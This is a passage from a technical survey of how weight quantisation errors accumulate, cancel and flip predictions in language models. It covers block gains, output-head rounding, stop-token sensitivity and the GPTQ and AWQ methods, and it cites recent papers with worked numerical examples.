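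They also changed the strength of one block's contribution and found that the next block adjusted its correction to match. This kind of adjustment would cancel part of a rounding error. The effect was clearest in the first two thirds of each model, which roughly matches the blocks where Chen and colleagues saw the strongest cancellation.

However, the two effects may not be the same. Patrawala and colleagues describe one block reversing part of the previous block's update, whereas an inherited error accumulates across all the earlier blocks. They found no such reversal in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. If the same mechanism protects quantised models, rounding errors should grow faster in those two families, so measuring that growth would be a useful test.

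Models also differ in how updates relate to the whole hidden state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tends to erase what is already there, while most blocks in Qwen3-32B reinforce it.

### Repair after removing a component

Before this work on rounding, researchers had noticed that models often compensate when part of them is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer caused another to make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause.

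Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, the units that make up a block's attention part. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the correct token's logit fell. They compared this drop with the head's direct effect, the amount its output contributes to that logit without going through any later component. In one of their examples, a head contributes 0.5 directly, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3.

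One of the mechanisms they found would also reduce rounding errors. Some neurons in later feed-forward layers normally erase part of what earlier components write, and they stop doing so when that earlier output is removed. Suppose these neurons erase 60% of a head's contribution of 0.5, leaving 0.2. Removing the head then loses only 0.2, which looks like repair. If a rounding error adds an unwanted 0.5 in the same direction, the same neurons erase 0.3 of it.

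The final rescaling of the hidden state also repairs some of the damage. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including the other contributions to the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this. This matters less for four-bit rounding, which mostly changes the hidden state's direction rather than its length.

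Repair was also incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components barely compensated on some tokens and overcorrected on others. An average cancellation of 50 or 60% could likewise hide large differences between individual predictions.

### Model size and the gain of each block

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured whether blocks shrink or amplify the error they receive. They used GPTQ to quantise five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, to three bits. They then passed the corrupted and clean hidden states through the same full-precision block, so any difference between the outputs came from the inherited error alone.

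The propagation gain G is the squared relative error after the block divided by the squared relative error before it. If Q is the squared relative error that the block's own rounding adds, then approximately

R(ℓ)² ≈ G(ℓ) × R(ℓ−1)² + Q(ℓ)

A gain above 1 amplifies the error inherited from earlier blocks, and small differences in gain compound over many blocks. Ten blocks with a gain of 1.1 multiply the squared error by 2.6, while ten with a gain of 0.98 reduce it to 82% of the original.

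In the smaller models, the gain stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the network. The larger models mostly passed the error on unchanged or reduced it slightly, apart from a few isolated blocks with high gains. They also tended to add less new error in each block. In all the models, most of the total error was inherited from earlier blocks.

This pattern matches how well the models kept their abilities. The table shows the share of each model's above-chance benchmark performance that survived GPTQ:

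| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 bits | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |

Amplification in the small models is consistent with the cancellation that Chen and colleagues found, because a block's response to an inherited error can have a part that opposes the error and a larger part at right angles to it. If the inherited error has length 3, the response has length 4, and the cosine between them is −0.5, the resulting error has length 3.6. If the hidden state keeps the same length, the gain in squared relative error is 13/9, or about 1.4.

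The formula accounts for most of the variation in accumulated error using only the measured gains and new errors. Zhou and colleagues report an R² (the share of variation explained, on a logarithmic scale) of 0.98 for HellaSwag and 0.92 for GSM8K.

I'm less sure about the comparison of gains between model sizes. The gains are calculated from errors summed over all tokens and all entries of the hidden state, so a few very large entries can dominate them. Zhou and colleagues used a similar total, also summed over the layers, to predict which of two differently sized models would keep more of its performance. It was right in 47.7% of pairs, no better than chance, whereas measures based on the typical entry were right in about 88%. The typical entry also has less accumulated error in the larger models across most layers, so larger models do seem to have an advantage, but it's less clear how much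 of it comes from lower gains.

### Early errors and different kinds of text

Each later block multiplies an early error by its gain, while an error in the last block goes straight to the output. The position of an error should therefore matter, and *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) offers some evidence that it does. Thomas rounded two models with about 3 billion weights to three bits and then trained small corrections for their matrices.

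In Llama-3.2-3B, the worst errors were in blocks 7 to 14 of 28. Correcting only the first half of the blocks recovered 43 percentage points more of the lost perplexity than correcting only the second half, averaged over four languages. In Qwen2.5-3B, where the worst errors came later, the two halves gave similar results.

These results call for caution because correcting only the first half of Llama's blocks worked 10 points better than correcting all of them, which suggests that the training of the corrections affected the result. Correcting only blocks 7 to 14 was no better than correcting every block, so the evidence favours repairing the early part of the network broadly over repairing just the worst blocks.

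How fast relative error grows also depends on the text. In the later blocks of Qwen3-32B, it grows faster on GSM8K's maths solutions than on C4's web pages. Chen and colleagues traced much of this to the hidden state, which has a smaller norm on the maths text. The updates are about the same size on both, so their errors are larger relative to the hidden state on GSM8K. When they rescaled the updates from block 36 onwards to match C4's ratio of update size to hidden-state size, the final squared relative error on GSM8K fell from 0.121 to 0.062.

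### Rare positions where the error runs away

At a few positions in a text, the cancellation fails to keep the quantised model close to the original. Chen and colleagues looked for positions where the lengths of the two models' hidden states differed by more than 50% after at least one block. These made up about 0.28% of positions across their models and datasets, or between one and two in a 512-token passage. For Qwen3-32B on C4, the figure was 0.08%.

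They left these positions out of their main cancellation figures, so it is worth seeing what difference that makes. The table gives averages over several models and datasets:

| Largest length difference allowed | Positions kept | Final relative hidden error | Share of the added term cancelled by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.148 | 30.4% |
| 100% | 99.92% | 0.147 | 57.7% |
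| 50% | 99.72% | 0.147 | 50.4% |
| 25% | 98.62% | 0.144 | 50.2% |
| 10% | 89.34% | 0.136 | 51.8% |

The exact cut-off makes little difference, but including every position lowers the measured cancellation from about half to less than a third. Fewer than one position in a thousand causes most of that drop. The average final error barely changes, so the exclusions don't make quantisation look much safer on average than it is.

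At some positions with a runaway error, the model predicts a badly wrong next token, while at others its probabilities are nearly the same as the original model's. At the same rate, a chain of thought with 20,000 tokens would contain about 56 such positions, though Chen and colleagues didn't measure how these errors affect long answers.

### How training might produce the cancellation

The cancellation develops during pretraining. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between inherited and new errors in copies of OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models saved at different stages of training. The cosine was close to zero at the start and negative in most blocks by the end. Patrawala and colleagues saw a similar change in the undamaged OLMo 7B. Its neighbouring blocks showed no consistent correction at 5% of training but had begun to oppose each other by 21%.

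These models learned to reduce rounding errors even though none of them had to cope with rounded weights during training. Chen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the randomness of training may be responsible. Each training step uses a small random sample of text, which nudges the weights in a slightly different direction, and this may favour models that tolerate small changes. Other training choices, such as the learning rate, also affect how much quantisation harms a model.

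Alternatively, the cancellation may be a by-product of how the model normally computes. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that blocks write tentative features into the hidden state and later blocks remove those that don't fit the context. Rushing and Nanda discuss a related hypothesis, in which each block refines a running estimate of the next token. A block that moves many different estimates toward the same answer would also shrink an error in its input, whether it came from a misleading word or a rounded weight.

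Both explanations could be true. Training otherwise identical models with different amounts of randomness would help distinguish them. If randomness causes the cancellation, less randomness should weaken it.

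## Damage at the output projections

Even after errors from different blocks partly cancel, the final hidden error in the quantised Qwen3-32B is about 24.5% as long as the hidden state, averaged over C4, WikiText-103 and GSM8K. Chen and colleagues left the output head in BF16, so their results show how an intact head turns that error into wrong scores. Damage to the head's own weights has a different effect because only the softmax comes after the head.

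### How an intact head reduces an error

An error can change a hidden state's length or its direction. If ρ is the length of the quantised state divided by the length of the original, and α is the angle between the two, the squared relative error is exactly

R² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − cos α)

The second term, which measures the change in direction, makes up 88.9 to 98.7% of the total, depending on the block. After the final rescaling, the original and quantised head inputs differ in length by only 3.7% on average, but they point 12.47 degrees apart.

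For a head input x, the score of the token with row w(k) can be written as

z(k) = ‖w(k)‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ(k)

where θ(k) is the angle between the row and x. The row is intact and the length of x hardly changes, so the score depends mostly on what happens to this angle. When x turns by 12.47 degrees, the angle to a token row changes by only 0.159 degrees on average across the vocabulary, about 79 times less.

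We can picture x as an arrow from the centre of a globe to the North Pole, and a token's row as an arrow from the centre to London. Tipping x one degree toward London reduces the angle between the arrows by one degree, while tipping it at right angles to that direction hardly changes the angle. Averaged over every direction in which x could tip, the angle changes by 64% as much as x does.

Qwen3-32B's head input has 5,120 dimensions, which leaves 5,119 independent directions at right angles to x. Only one of them leads straight toward or away from a given row, and a random turn has very little of its movement along that one. For d dimensions the average share is approximately

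√(2 / (π(d − 1)))

For 5,120 dimensions this is 0.0112, a reduction by a factor of 89.7. The predicted change in angle is therefore 0.139 degrees, slightly less than the 0.159 degrees that Chen and colleagues measured.

### Why likely tokens are steadier but can still flip

From the same geometry, Chen and colleagues derive the relative change in a token's score:

Δz(k) / z(k) = (ρ cos α − 1) + ρ × sin α × tan θ(k) × q(k)

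Here q(k) is the part of the turn that points toward or away from row k, and its average size is the 0.0112 above. The first term is the same for every token. With no change in length, a turn of 12.47 degrees shrinks all the scores by 2.4%, which leaves their order intact. The second term differs between tokens and grows with the angle:

| Angle between token row and head input | Average token-specific change in score |
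|---|---|
| 60° | 0.4% |
| 75° | 0.9% |
| 85° | 2.8% |
| 89° | 13.8% |

High-ranked tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their scores change less in percentage terms. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in several models.

Most high scores move by a few per cent at most, but this can still change which token scores highest. Suppose the lengths of a row and of x multiply to 40. A token whose row is at 60 degrees to x then scores 20, and a change of 0.4% moves its score by about 0.08. A token at 85 degrees scores 3.5, and a change of 2.8% moves its score by almost the same amount, about 0.10. If token A scores 20.1 and token B scores 20.0, changes of this size can reverse their order.

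The log-probabilities of likely tokens are also steadier, and here the softmax helps. The exact change is

Δ ln p(k) = Δz(k) − Σ p(j) Δz(j) − KL

The sum is the average score change, weighted by the original probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.95 supplies most of that average, so 95% of its score change cancels, while almost none of a very unlikely token's change does. The 2.4% shrinkage adds to this difference, because it barely changes the gap between two leading tokens but brings a token scoring 15 below the top one about 0.35 closer to it. Chen and colleagues examined three sample positions, one from each dataset, and found that the probabilities of the tokens ranked 29th and 30th changed 2.5 to 4.4 times as much, in relative terms, as those of the top five.

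This analysis assumes that the error turns x in a random direction, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not. The measured changes of angle are only 14% larger than predicted, which is good agreement for a typical token. But an average over a whole vocabulary can't detect an error that turns x toward one particular row. If x turned straight toward a row at 60 degrees, the angle would fall to about 47.5 degrees and the score in the example would rise from 20 to 27, but the average would barely change. The theory therefore explains ordinary positions better than the rare ones where the quantised model goes badly wrong.

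### Noise in the head's own weights

Now suppose that x is correct but every weight in the head carries an independent random error ε with standard deviation s. The error in token k's score is

e(k) = Σ ε(k,i) × x(i)

with the sum running over the entries of x. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance of e(k) is s² Σ x(i)², and its standard deviation is

σ = s × ‖x‖

If x has 5,120 entries of typical size 1, its length is about 72, and weight noise of 0.007 produces score noise of 0.5.

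The top token and its rival each receive their own error, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. A token with a margin of m therefore falls behind that rival with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for three noise levels:

| Margin | Top token's probability relative to its rival's | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
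|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.2 times | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | almost 0 | 0.2% | 8% |

Doubling the noise has the same effect on how often predictions flip as halving the margin. At σ = 0.5, predictions with a margin of 2 almost never flip, while a quarter of those with a margin of 0.5 do.

A real vocabulary contains many rivals. The largest of 150,000 independent errors is usually about 4.5σ. At σ = 0.5, it raises one arbitrary token by about 2.2, which is too little to put a token that trails by 10 in first place. At σ = 3, it adds more than 13, so a token with no connection to the text can rank first. A large vocabulary is therefore a danger mainly when the noise is already severe.

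Noise in the head also separates the scores of tokens that errors from the blocks would move together. A block error alters x, which is the same for every row, so the gap between the scores of tokens A and B changes by (w(A) − w(B)) · Δx. If "big" and "large" have similar rows, their scores rise and fall together. For two rows of equal length with a cosine of 0.9, the gap typically moves about a third as much as it would if the rows were perpendicular. Independent noise in the head gives each row its own error, so similarity between rows does not reduce the change in the gap.

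### Errors that the softmax ignores

Subtracting the same vector a from every row of the head does not change the output probabilities, because it lowers every score by a · x and the softmax cancels a change that all scores share.

Shifting the head changes how its weights round during quantisation. In the earlier group of weights 0.07, 0.012, −0.034 and 0.004, a neighbouring weight of 0.7 made the rounding steps ten times coarser. If every row of the head had 0.7 in that position, an engineer could subtract 0.7 there from every row and restore the finer steps without changing any prediction.

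In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) used this freedom by subtracting t times the average of all the rows from each row before rounding. They tried 14 values of t between −2 and 8 and kept the one with the lowest KL divergence on separate validation text. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, round-to-nearest at four bits gave a KL divergence of 1.23 with the original head, 0.81 with t = 1 and 0.35 with t = 4.

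The best shift is not the one that makes the weights smallest, since t = 1 does that. Nor is it the one with the smallest total score error. For small errors, KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(k) × (e(k) − ē)²

where ē is the average score error weighted by the original probabilities. An error on an improbable token costs almost nothing. (For independent noise, the average comes to ½σ²(1 − Σ p(k)²). At σ = 0.5 this is 0.07 for probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, but only 0.01 for 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01.)

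Kadav and colleagues grouped Phi-4-mini's tokens by their original probability to see where the errors fell. For this test they used a rounding method that fits each group's scale to reduce errors on weights with large inputs:

| Original probability of the token | Share of all probability | Squared score error, original head | Squared score error, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 84.8% | 35 | 13 |
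| From one in a million to 1% | 15.0% | 10,813 | 5,279 |
| Below one in a million | 0.2% | 132,570 | 288,853 |

The total error roughly doubled, but KL divergence fell from 0.94 to 0.26 because nearly all of the extra error was on tokens the model would almost never choose.

A shift common to all scores cancels exactly only in a plain softmax. Gemma 4 first passes its scores through a curve that limits extreme values, so the shift would change the gaps between them. For that model, Kadav and colleagues add the removed amount back before applying the curve.

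### How much a four-bit head costs

Developers often call a model "four-bit" even when its output head is still stored in 16 bits. *ARCHead* (Kocabay, Akkuş and Yüksel, 2026) examined two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, one quantised with AWQ and the other with bitsandbytes, a widely used quantisation library. In both, the head was still in BF16 and took up 1.18 gigabytes.

They then left the blocks in BF16 and quantised only the head:

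| Head of Qwen3-8B-Base | Rise in perplexity | KL divergence | Positions with the same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.7% | 0.001 | 97.6% |
| 4 bits, plain rounding in groups | 15.1% | 0.167 | 77.0% |
| ARCHead, similar size to 4 bits | 0.7% | 0.011 | 93.1% |

Quantising all the blocks to four bits raised the same model's perplexity by 4.7% with AWQ and by 10.8% with bitsandbytes. Plain rounding of one matrix did more damage than either method.

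ARCHead shows that storing the head in four bits need not do so much damage. It corrects the four-bit head with small, more precise matrices. Kocabay and colleagues fit the last of these corrections to the errors that matter most for typical head inputs. These inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so a weight error along a common direction disturbs far more predictions than an equally large error along a rare one. Removing this final correction raises perplexity by 13.4%.

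In the eight-bit row, perplexity rises more than it does for ARCHead, although KL divergence is about nine times smaller. Perplexity alone therefore isn't enough to rank the two heads.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models whose blocks combine attention with Mamba layers, which keep a compact running summary of the text. In an automatic search for the best precision of each matrix, the head accounted for nearly half of the model's total sensitivity to the four-bit format NVFP4. But rounding the head's weights to four bits did not change benchmark accuracy. It did disturb the margin between stopping and continuing an answer, and NVIDIA recommends at least eight bits for the head to keep answers from growing longer.

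### Why the results differ

Vocabulary size is a natural suspect, since every token adds a row and a possible rival. Kocabay and colleagues' results count against it:

| Model | Vocabulary | Entries in the hidden state | Rise in perplexity with a plain 4-bit head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 151,936 | 4,096 | 15.1% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 151,936 | 2,048 | 5.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 2,560 | 1.3% |

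The three models' losses don't follow the order of their vocabulary sizes or hidden-state widths. The model with the largest vocabulary has the smallest loss, and two models with equally large vocabularies have losses that differ threefold.

The rounding method matters a great deal, but only for some heads. Kadav and colleagues give the KL divergence for heads rounded to four-bit integers in groups of 128, with everything else in BF16. The middle column uses the fitted scales described above:

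| Head | Round-to-nearest | Fitted scales | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-1.7B | 2.13 | 0.584 | 0.009 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.23 | 0.936 | 0.158 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.594 | 0.037 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Under round-to-nearest, the worst output head has about 180 times the KL divergence of the best. GPTQ removes almost all of the damage in XGLM and most of it in Phi, but Gemma 4 had little damage to remove. Kocabay and colleagues also found Gemma 4's head easy to round, so a quirk of one team's software is unlikely to explain the result. When they quantised the head of Qwen3-8B-Base, perplexity rose by only about 1% with GPTQ, compared with 15% with plain rounding.

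The weak heads cause serious problems in a running system. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on WikiText rose from 11.65 to 40.57 with a head quantised by round-to-nearest, to 13.67 with GPTQ, and to 12.23 with GPTQ and the shift.

In at least some models, a head calibrated on English text can look almost undamaged in English but be badly damaged in another language. Kadav and colleagues fitted GPTQ to English articles and then tested the heads on translations of the same sentences. BLOOM's KL divergence was 0.06 in English, 0.71 in French, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.95 in Hindi. XGLM's stayed below 0.06 in all six languages.

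Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the plain four-bit head changed 23% of top tokens, but its HellaSwag score fell only from 50.4% to 50.0% and its TruthfulQA score from 53.5% to 53.1%, while WinoGrande rose from 63.2% to 64.8%. Multiple-choice tests miss most changes of this kind, and these scores are also imprecise. All of the reported HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which would fit a sample of about 250 questions. With so few questions, a real loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Kocabay and colleagues present the scores only as a check for obvious failures.

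NVIDIA's unchanged accuracy doesn't contradict the much worse perplexity reported elsewhere. Its number format, NVFP4, may also help because it uses groups of 16 weights, compared with 128 in Kadav and colleagues' tests. But the three papers tested different models, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the format. The best-supported explanations are the model and the rounding method.

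### Deciding when to stop

A reasoning model has to produce a particular token to end its chain of thought. Only one of the output projection's more than a hundred thousand rows scores that token, and the model needs to select it only once in a long answer. An error in its score can therefore make answers much longer while barely changing accuracy or the average KL divergence.

The effect depends on how clear the decision is. Suppose that damage lowers the stop token's score by 0.5 relative to all the others:

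| Original probability of stopping | After the damage |
|---|---|
| 0.994 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.043 | 0.027 |

A model that gives the stop token a probability of 0.994 at the right moment will almost certainly still stop after the damage. When the probability is 0.043 at each opportunity, the model takes 23 opportunities on average to stop, and the damage raises this to about 38.

Errors in the output head could have an especially persistent effect on when a model stops reasoning. Rounding gives the stop token's row of weights a fixed error, so similar inputs to the head produce similar errors in that token's score. If the inputs at the end of one line of reasoning resemble those at the end of the next, the error may shift the stop token's score in the same direction each time. This follows from the head's arithmetic, but NVIDIA's main results don't test it directly.

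NVIDIA studied a more extreme failure, the runaway loop, in which a model keeps reopening a question it has already settled until it reaches its token limit. On Tau3 Banking, an agent test with a simulated user, an early version of Nemotron 3.5 Super looped in 19.7% of attempts at BF16. Rounding the weights of its experts (the alternative feed-forward parts in a mixture-of-experts model) to four bits raised the rate to 28.2%, while with eight-bit experts it was 17.9%. Returning the output head to BF16 did not reduce looping.

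The runaway loops therefore seem to be a separate problem from the head's effect on answer length. In the loops, the head mostly passes on an error that started in the blocks.

NVIDIA also measured the stop probabilities directly, with the head in BF16. The median probability of stopping was 0.994 at positions where the early model stopped and about two in a billion elsewhere. In the 23 attempts where the model had closed its reasoning, four-bit experts never prevented a stop, though they made stopping less likely in 17.

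The damage probably matters mainly at the few positions where stopping is plausible but not certain. NVIDIA suggests instead that small shifts at ordinary positions add up over a long answer, but the stop probability at a typical position is two in a billion. Even over 35,000 such positions, the total chance of stopping is less than one in ten thousand, so halving or doubling it makes no practical difference. In a sample of ten runaway attempts, the median of the highest stop probability the early model reached in each attempt was only 0.043.

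More training largely removed the problem. After the model learned from several specialised teacher models, the median peak on the same prompts was 0.729, and loops fell to 1 of 776 attempts at BF16 and 3 with four-bit experts. Four-bit rounding now moved the decision toward stopping in 20 of 24 attempts. The same kind of rounding can therefore lengthen the answers of one version of a model and do little harm to the next, depending on how firmly the model has learned when to stop.

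Released models complicate the advice about the head, because a four-bit head doesn't always make answers longer. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3.5 Super an eight-bit head, but the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has a four-bit one, and its quantised version wrote 3.6% fewer tokens than the BF16 original. Longer answers are less likely if the developer chooses among candidate versions partly by answer length, as NVIDIA did.

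Average answer length can also mislead if it leaves out unfinished attempts. For Super, NVIDIA reports a rise of 0.44% across 36 benchmarks, excluding unfinished attempts on the programming test Terminal-Bench. About 4.5% of attempts on that test ran to roughly 700,000 tokens each. Including the unfinished attempts raises the overall increase to 2.99%, and the increase on Terminal-Bench from 0.2% to 15.7%.

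### Errors in o_proj and down_proj

If a signal v enters a block output projection P, output entry i is Σ P(i,j) × v(j), summed over j. An error ε in the weight P(i,j) changes that entry by ε × v(j), so the damage depends on the signal as well as on the weight. A few extremely large signals in down_proj make super weights possible.

If every weight in the matrix carries independent noise of size s, each entry of the result has an error of about s × ‖v‖. Over d entries, the whole error vector has a length of about

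s × ‖v‖ × √d

The error from a damaged output projection has a random direction, as Chen and colleagues' calculation for an intact head assumes. If the damaged matrix is in the last block, the error goes straight to the final rescaling and the head, and its effect on any one token is small unless the error vector is long. If the matrix is in an earlier block, later blocks may cancel part of the error or amplify it.

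NVIDIA describes attention's output projection, o_proj, as vulnerable but tolerant of eight-bit weights. Its long-context tests support this only indirectly, because every quantised version tested had o_proj at eight bits. When the model had to retrieve one of several nearly identical passages, accuracy fell by 2.8 points even with attention's other projections kept in BF16. The four-bit experts, the compressed attention cache or o_proj itself could have caused that loss.

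The output projection of the Mamba layers does the same job as o_proj, and NVIDIA tested it at four bits. On Tau3 Banking, the early model's output became 18.5% longer, but the rate of runaway loops and how often the model answered that it didn't know stayed the same. In the more thoroughly trained version, four-bit weights in this matrix produced longer output than eight-bit weights on all six benchmarks NVIDIA checked. The difference on Tau3 Banking was 2.4 standard errors, so the consistent direction across benchmarks is better evidence than the exact figure.

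The experts' down_proj matrices are harder to judge, because NVIDIA changed the precision of whole experts at once. With four-bit weights and inputs, the error in the experts' matrix products averaged 15% and exceeded 10% in 39 of 40 layers. Raising the experts to eight bits reduced the loops and shortened the early model's output on Tau3 Banking by 21.5%.

This result counts against the sensitivity search's ranking of the experts as among the safest parts to round. The search weights each matrix's error by its estimated effect on the training loss, which is averaged over many tokens. A rare failure to stop adds little to that average, so a matrix can look robust by this measure even if rounding it causes very long answers.

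NVIDIA looked in the later layers for the source of the loops and found that the selected experts contributed less to the output during runaway attempts, with a relative size of about 0.06 compared with 0.10 in normal ones. The drop is tied more closely to looping than to precision. In attempts that looped only at BF16, the contribution was 0.055 at BF16 and 0.093 at four bits, and the pattern reversed in attempts that looped only at four bits. The weak contribution may be a result of the looping rather than its cause.

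### Heads that share weights with the input embedding

Many models use one matrix as both the input embedding and the output head. Engineers call such a head tied.

Damage to a tied matrix affects both the input and the output of the model. An error in the row for "cat" changes the score of "cat" at every position. It also changes the starting hidden state wherever "cat" appears in the input, and that error passes into all the blocks. The output side uses every row at every step, but the input side uses only the rows for tokens that appear in the text, so damage to other rows has no effect there.

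When the input and output embeddings share weights, subtracting the same vector from every row still cancels in the softmax, but it also subtracts that vector from every token's starting hidden state, which may change the blocks' outputs.

Kadav and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the original matrix for the input and storing a separate four-bit copy as the head. For Phi-4-mini, this increased the weights' memory from 7.17 to 7.47 gibibytes but still made the model about 11% faster when generating a single reply, because the chip reads the whole head for each new token but only one row of the embedding.

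## Whether the pattern of an error matters as much as its size

Four-bit rounding changes each large weight matrix in Qwen3-32B by about 9.5%, and random noise can be scaled to change it by the same amount. The size of an error is enough to predict the damage if the model responds to both in the same way, but two copies with equally large errors can behave quite differently if it matters which weights increase and which decrease.

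The evidence that an error's size matters comes mostly from perplexity, which is averaged over a lot of text. The error's pattern has clearer effects on the output of a single matrix and on behaviour that depends on choices between nearly equal options.

### The case for size

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derived a simple rule for small errors. If t(ℓ) is the length of the error in matrix ℓ divided by the length of the matrix itself, with both treated as long vectors, then

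rise in perplexity ≈ Σ α(ℓ) × t(ℓ)²

The constant α(ℓ) depends on the model but not on the quantisation method. Halving every error should therefore cut the rise in perplexity to a quarter, whatever pattern the errors have.

The rule can leave out the pattern of an error only if two assumptions hold. The first is that training has brought the weights to a minimum of perplexity, where a small step in any direction has no first-order effect. This assumption is unnecessary if the errors average to zero. The second is that, within each matrix, errors of equal size raise perplexity by about the same amount in every direction.

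The rule predicted perplexity well between three and eight bits. Malinovskii and colleagues used it to design HIGGS, a method that needs no sample text. HIGGS mixes the weights with a random rotation, then picks rounding values that minimise the squared weight error. A version that also varied the number of bits between matrices sometimes beat GPTQ and AWQ at three to four bits, which is good evidence that the size of the error matters a lot. Combining HIGGS with GPTQ also gave very good results.

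At very low bit widths the errors are no longer small. The method with the lower error in one layer may then give the worse model, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026). In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that estimates of damage from gradients and second derivatives were too low by orders of magnitude, because they hold only very close to the original weights.

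### A larger weight error with a smaller output error

If a format can store weights only in steps of 0.01, rounding to nearest lowers weights of 0.014 and 0.024 by 0.004 each. Rounding the second weight up to 0.03 instead would be worse for that weight on its own, because its error would be 0.006.

| | Original | Both to nearest | Second weight up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.014, 0.024 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.03 |
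| Sum of squared weight errors | – | 0.000032 | 0.000052 |
| Output for inputs 10 and 10 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Output for inputs 10 and −10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

When both inputs are 10, the rounding with the larger weight error has an output error of 0.02 instead of 0.08, because its two errors partly cancel. When the inputs have opposite signs, rounding to nearest is better. The right choice therefore depends on how the inputs vary together. If they have the same average size and a correlation of c, the average squared output error is proportional to

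ε(1)² + ε(2)² + 2c × ε(1) × ε(2)

where ε(1) and ε(2) are the two weight errors. Rounding the second weight up wins if c is above 0.25.

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, showed how much the pattern of rounding errors can affect a real network's accuracy. They made 100 versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, by randomly rounding each first-layer weight up or down to four bits. These versions averaged 52.1% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for rounding to nearest, but 48 of them beat rounding to nearest and the best reached 63.1%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand categories.

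If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, this random rounding has twice the mean squared weight error of rounding to nearest, yet it did about as well on average. Rounding every weight up doubles the squared error again, but that increase alone can't plausibly explain a fall in accuracy from 52% to 0.1%. Errors that all have the same sign add up when the inputs are similar, as neighbouring pixels usually are.

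### How GPTQ and AWQ use the inputs

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, built this kind of cancellation into a practical method for language models. If X holds the inputs that a matrix W receives on calibration text, GPTQ looks for a rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time, then adjusts the unrounded columns to compensate for the error. Suppose it rounds two weights, 0.014 and 0.024, to the nearest 0.01. Rounding 0.014 down to 0.01 leaves an error of −0.004, so GPTQ adds 0.004 × c to the other weight, where c is the correlation between the two weights' inputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the second weight becomes 0.026 and rounds up to 0.03. With a correlation of 0.1, it becomes 0.0244 and rounds down to 0.02.

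For a whole row of weights, with H = 2XXᵀ, rounding weight q with an error of ε(q) changes every remaining weight j by

ε(q) × H⁻¹(j,q) / H⁻¹(q,q)

An older method chose the best weight to round next in each row. Frantar and colleagues found that almost any fixed order works nearly as well in large matrices. Every row can then use the same order and the same inverse matrix, which let them quantise a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one chip.

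A weight with a large rounding error may do little harm if its neighbours can compensate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *pQuant*, measure a weight's sensitivity by the output error that remains after all the others have adjusted. In the two-weight case the adjustment leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the squared output error, or 19% at a correlation of 0.9. (The second weight then has to be rounded too, which adds an error of its own.)

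GPTQ makes the output error of each matrix smaller but the weight error larger. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya measured a typical weight error of 11.5% per matrix with GPTQ, compared with 9.4% for round-to-nearest. GPTQ usually gives the better model, but the smaller output error doesn't guarantee it. Cross-entropy rose slightly more in Kaya's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B than in the round-to-nearest copy (0.043 against 0.038), and the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B failed completely.

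AWQ also uses the inputs, but only their average size. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) first tried keeping 1% of the input channels of OPT-6.7B in sixteen bits and rounding the rest to three bits. An input channel is all the weights in a matrix that multiply the same input entry.

| Channels kept in 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.54 |
| 1%, chosen at random | 24.23 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 22.37 |
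| 1% with the largest inputs | 11.39 |
| All | 10.86 |

Protecting the weights with the largest inputs removes almost all of the damage, because the input multiplies any error in the weight. Protecting the largest weights instead hardly helps.

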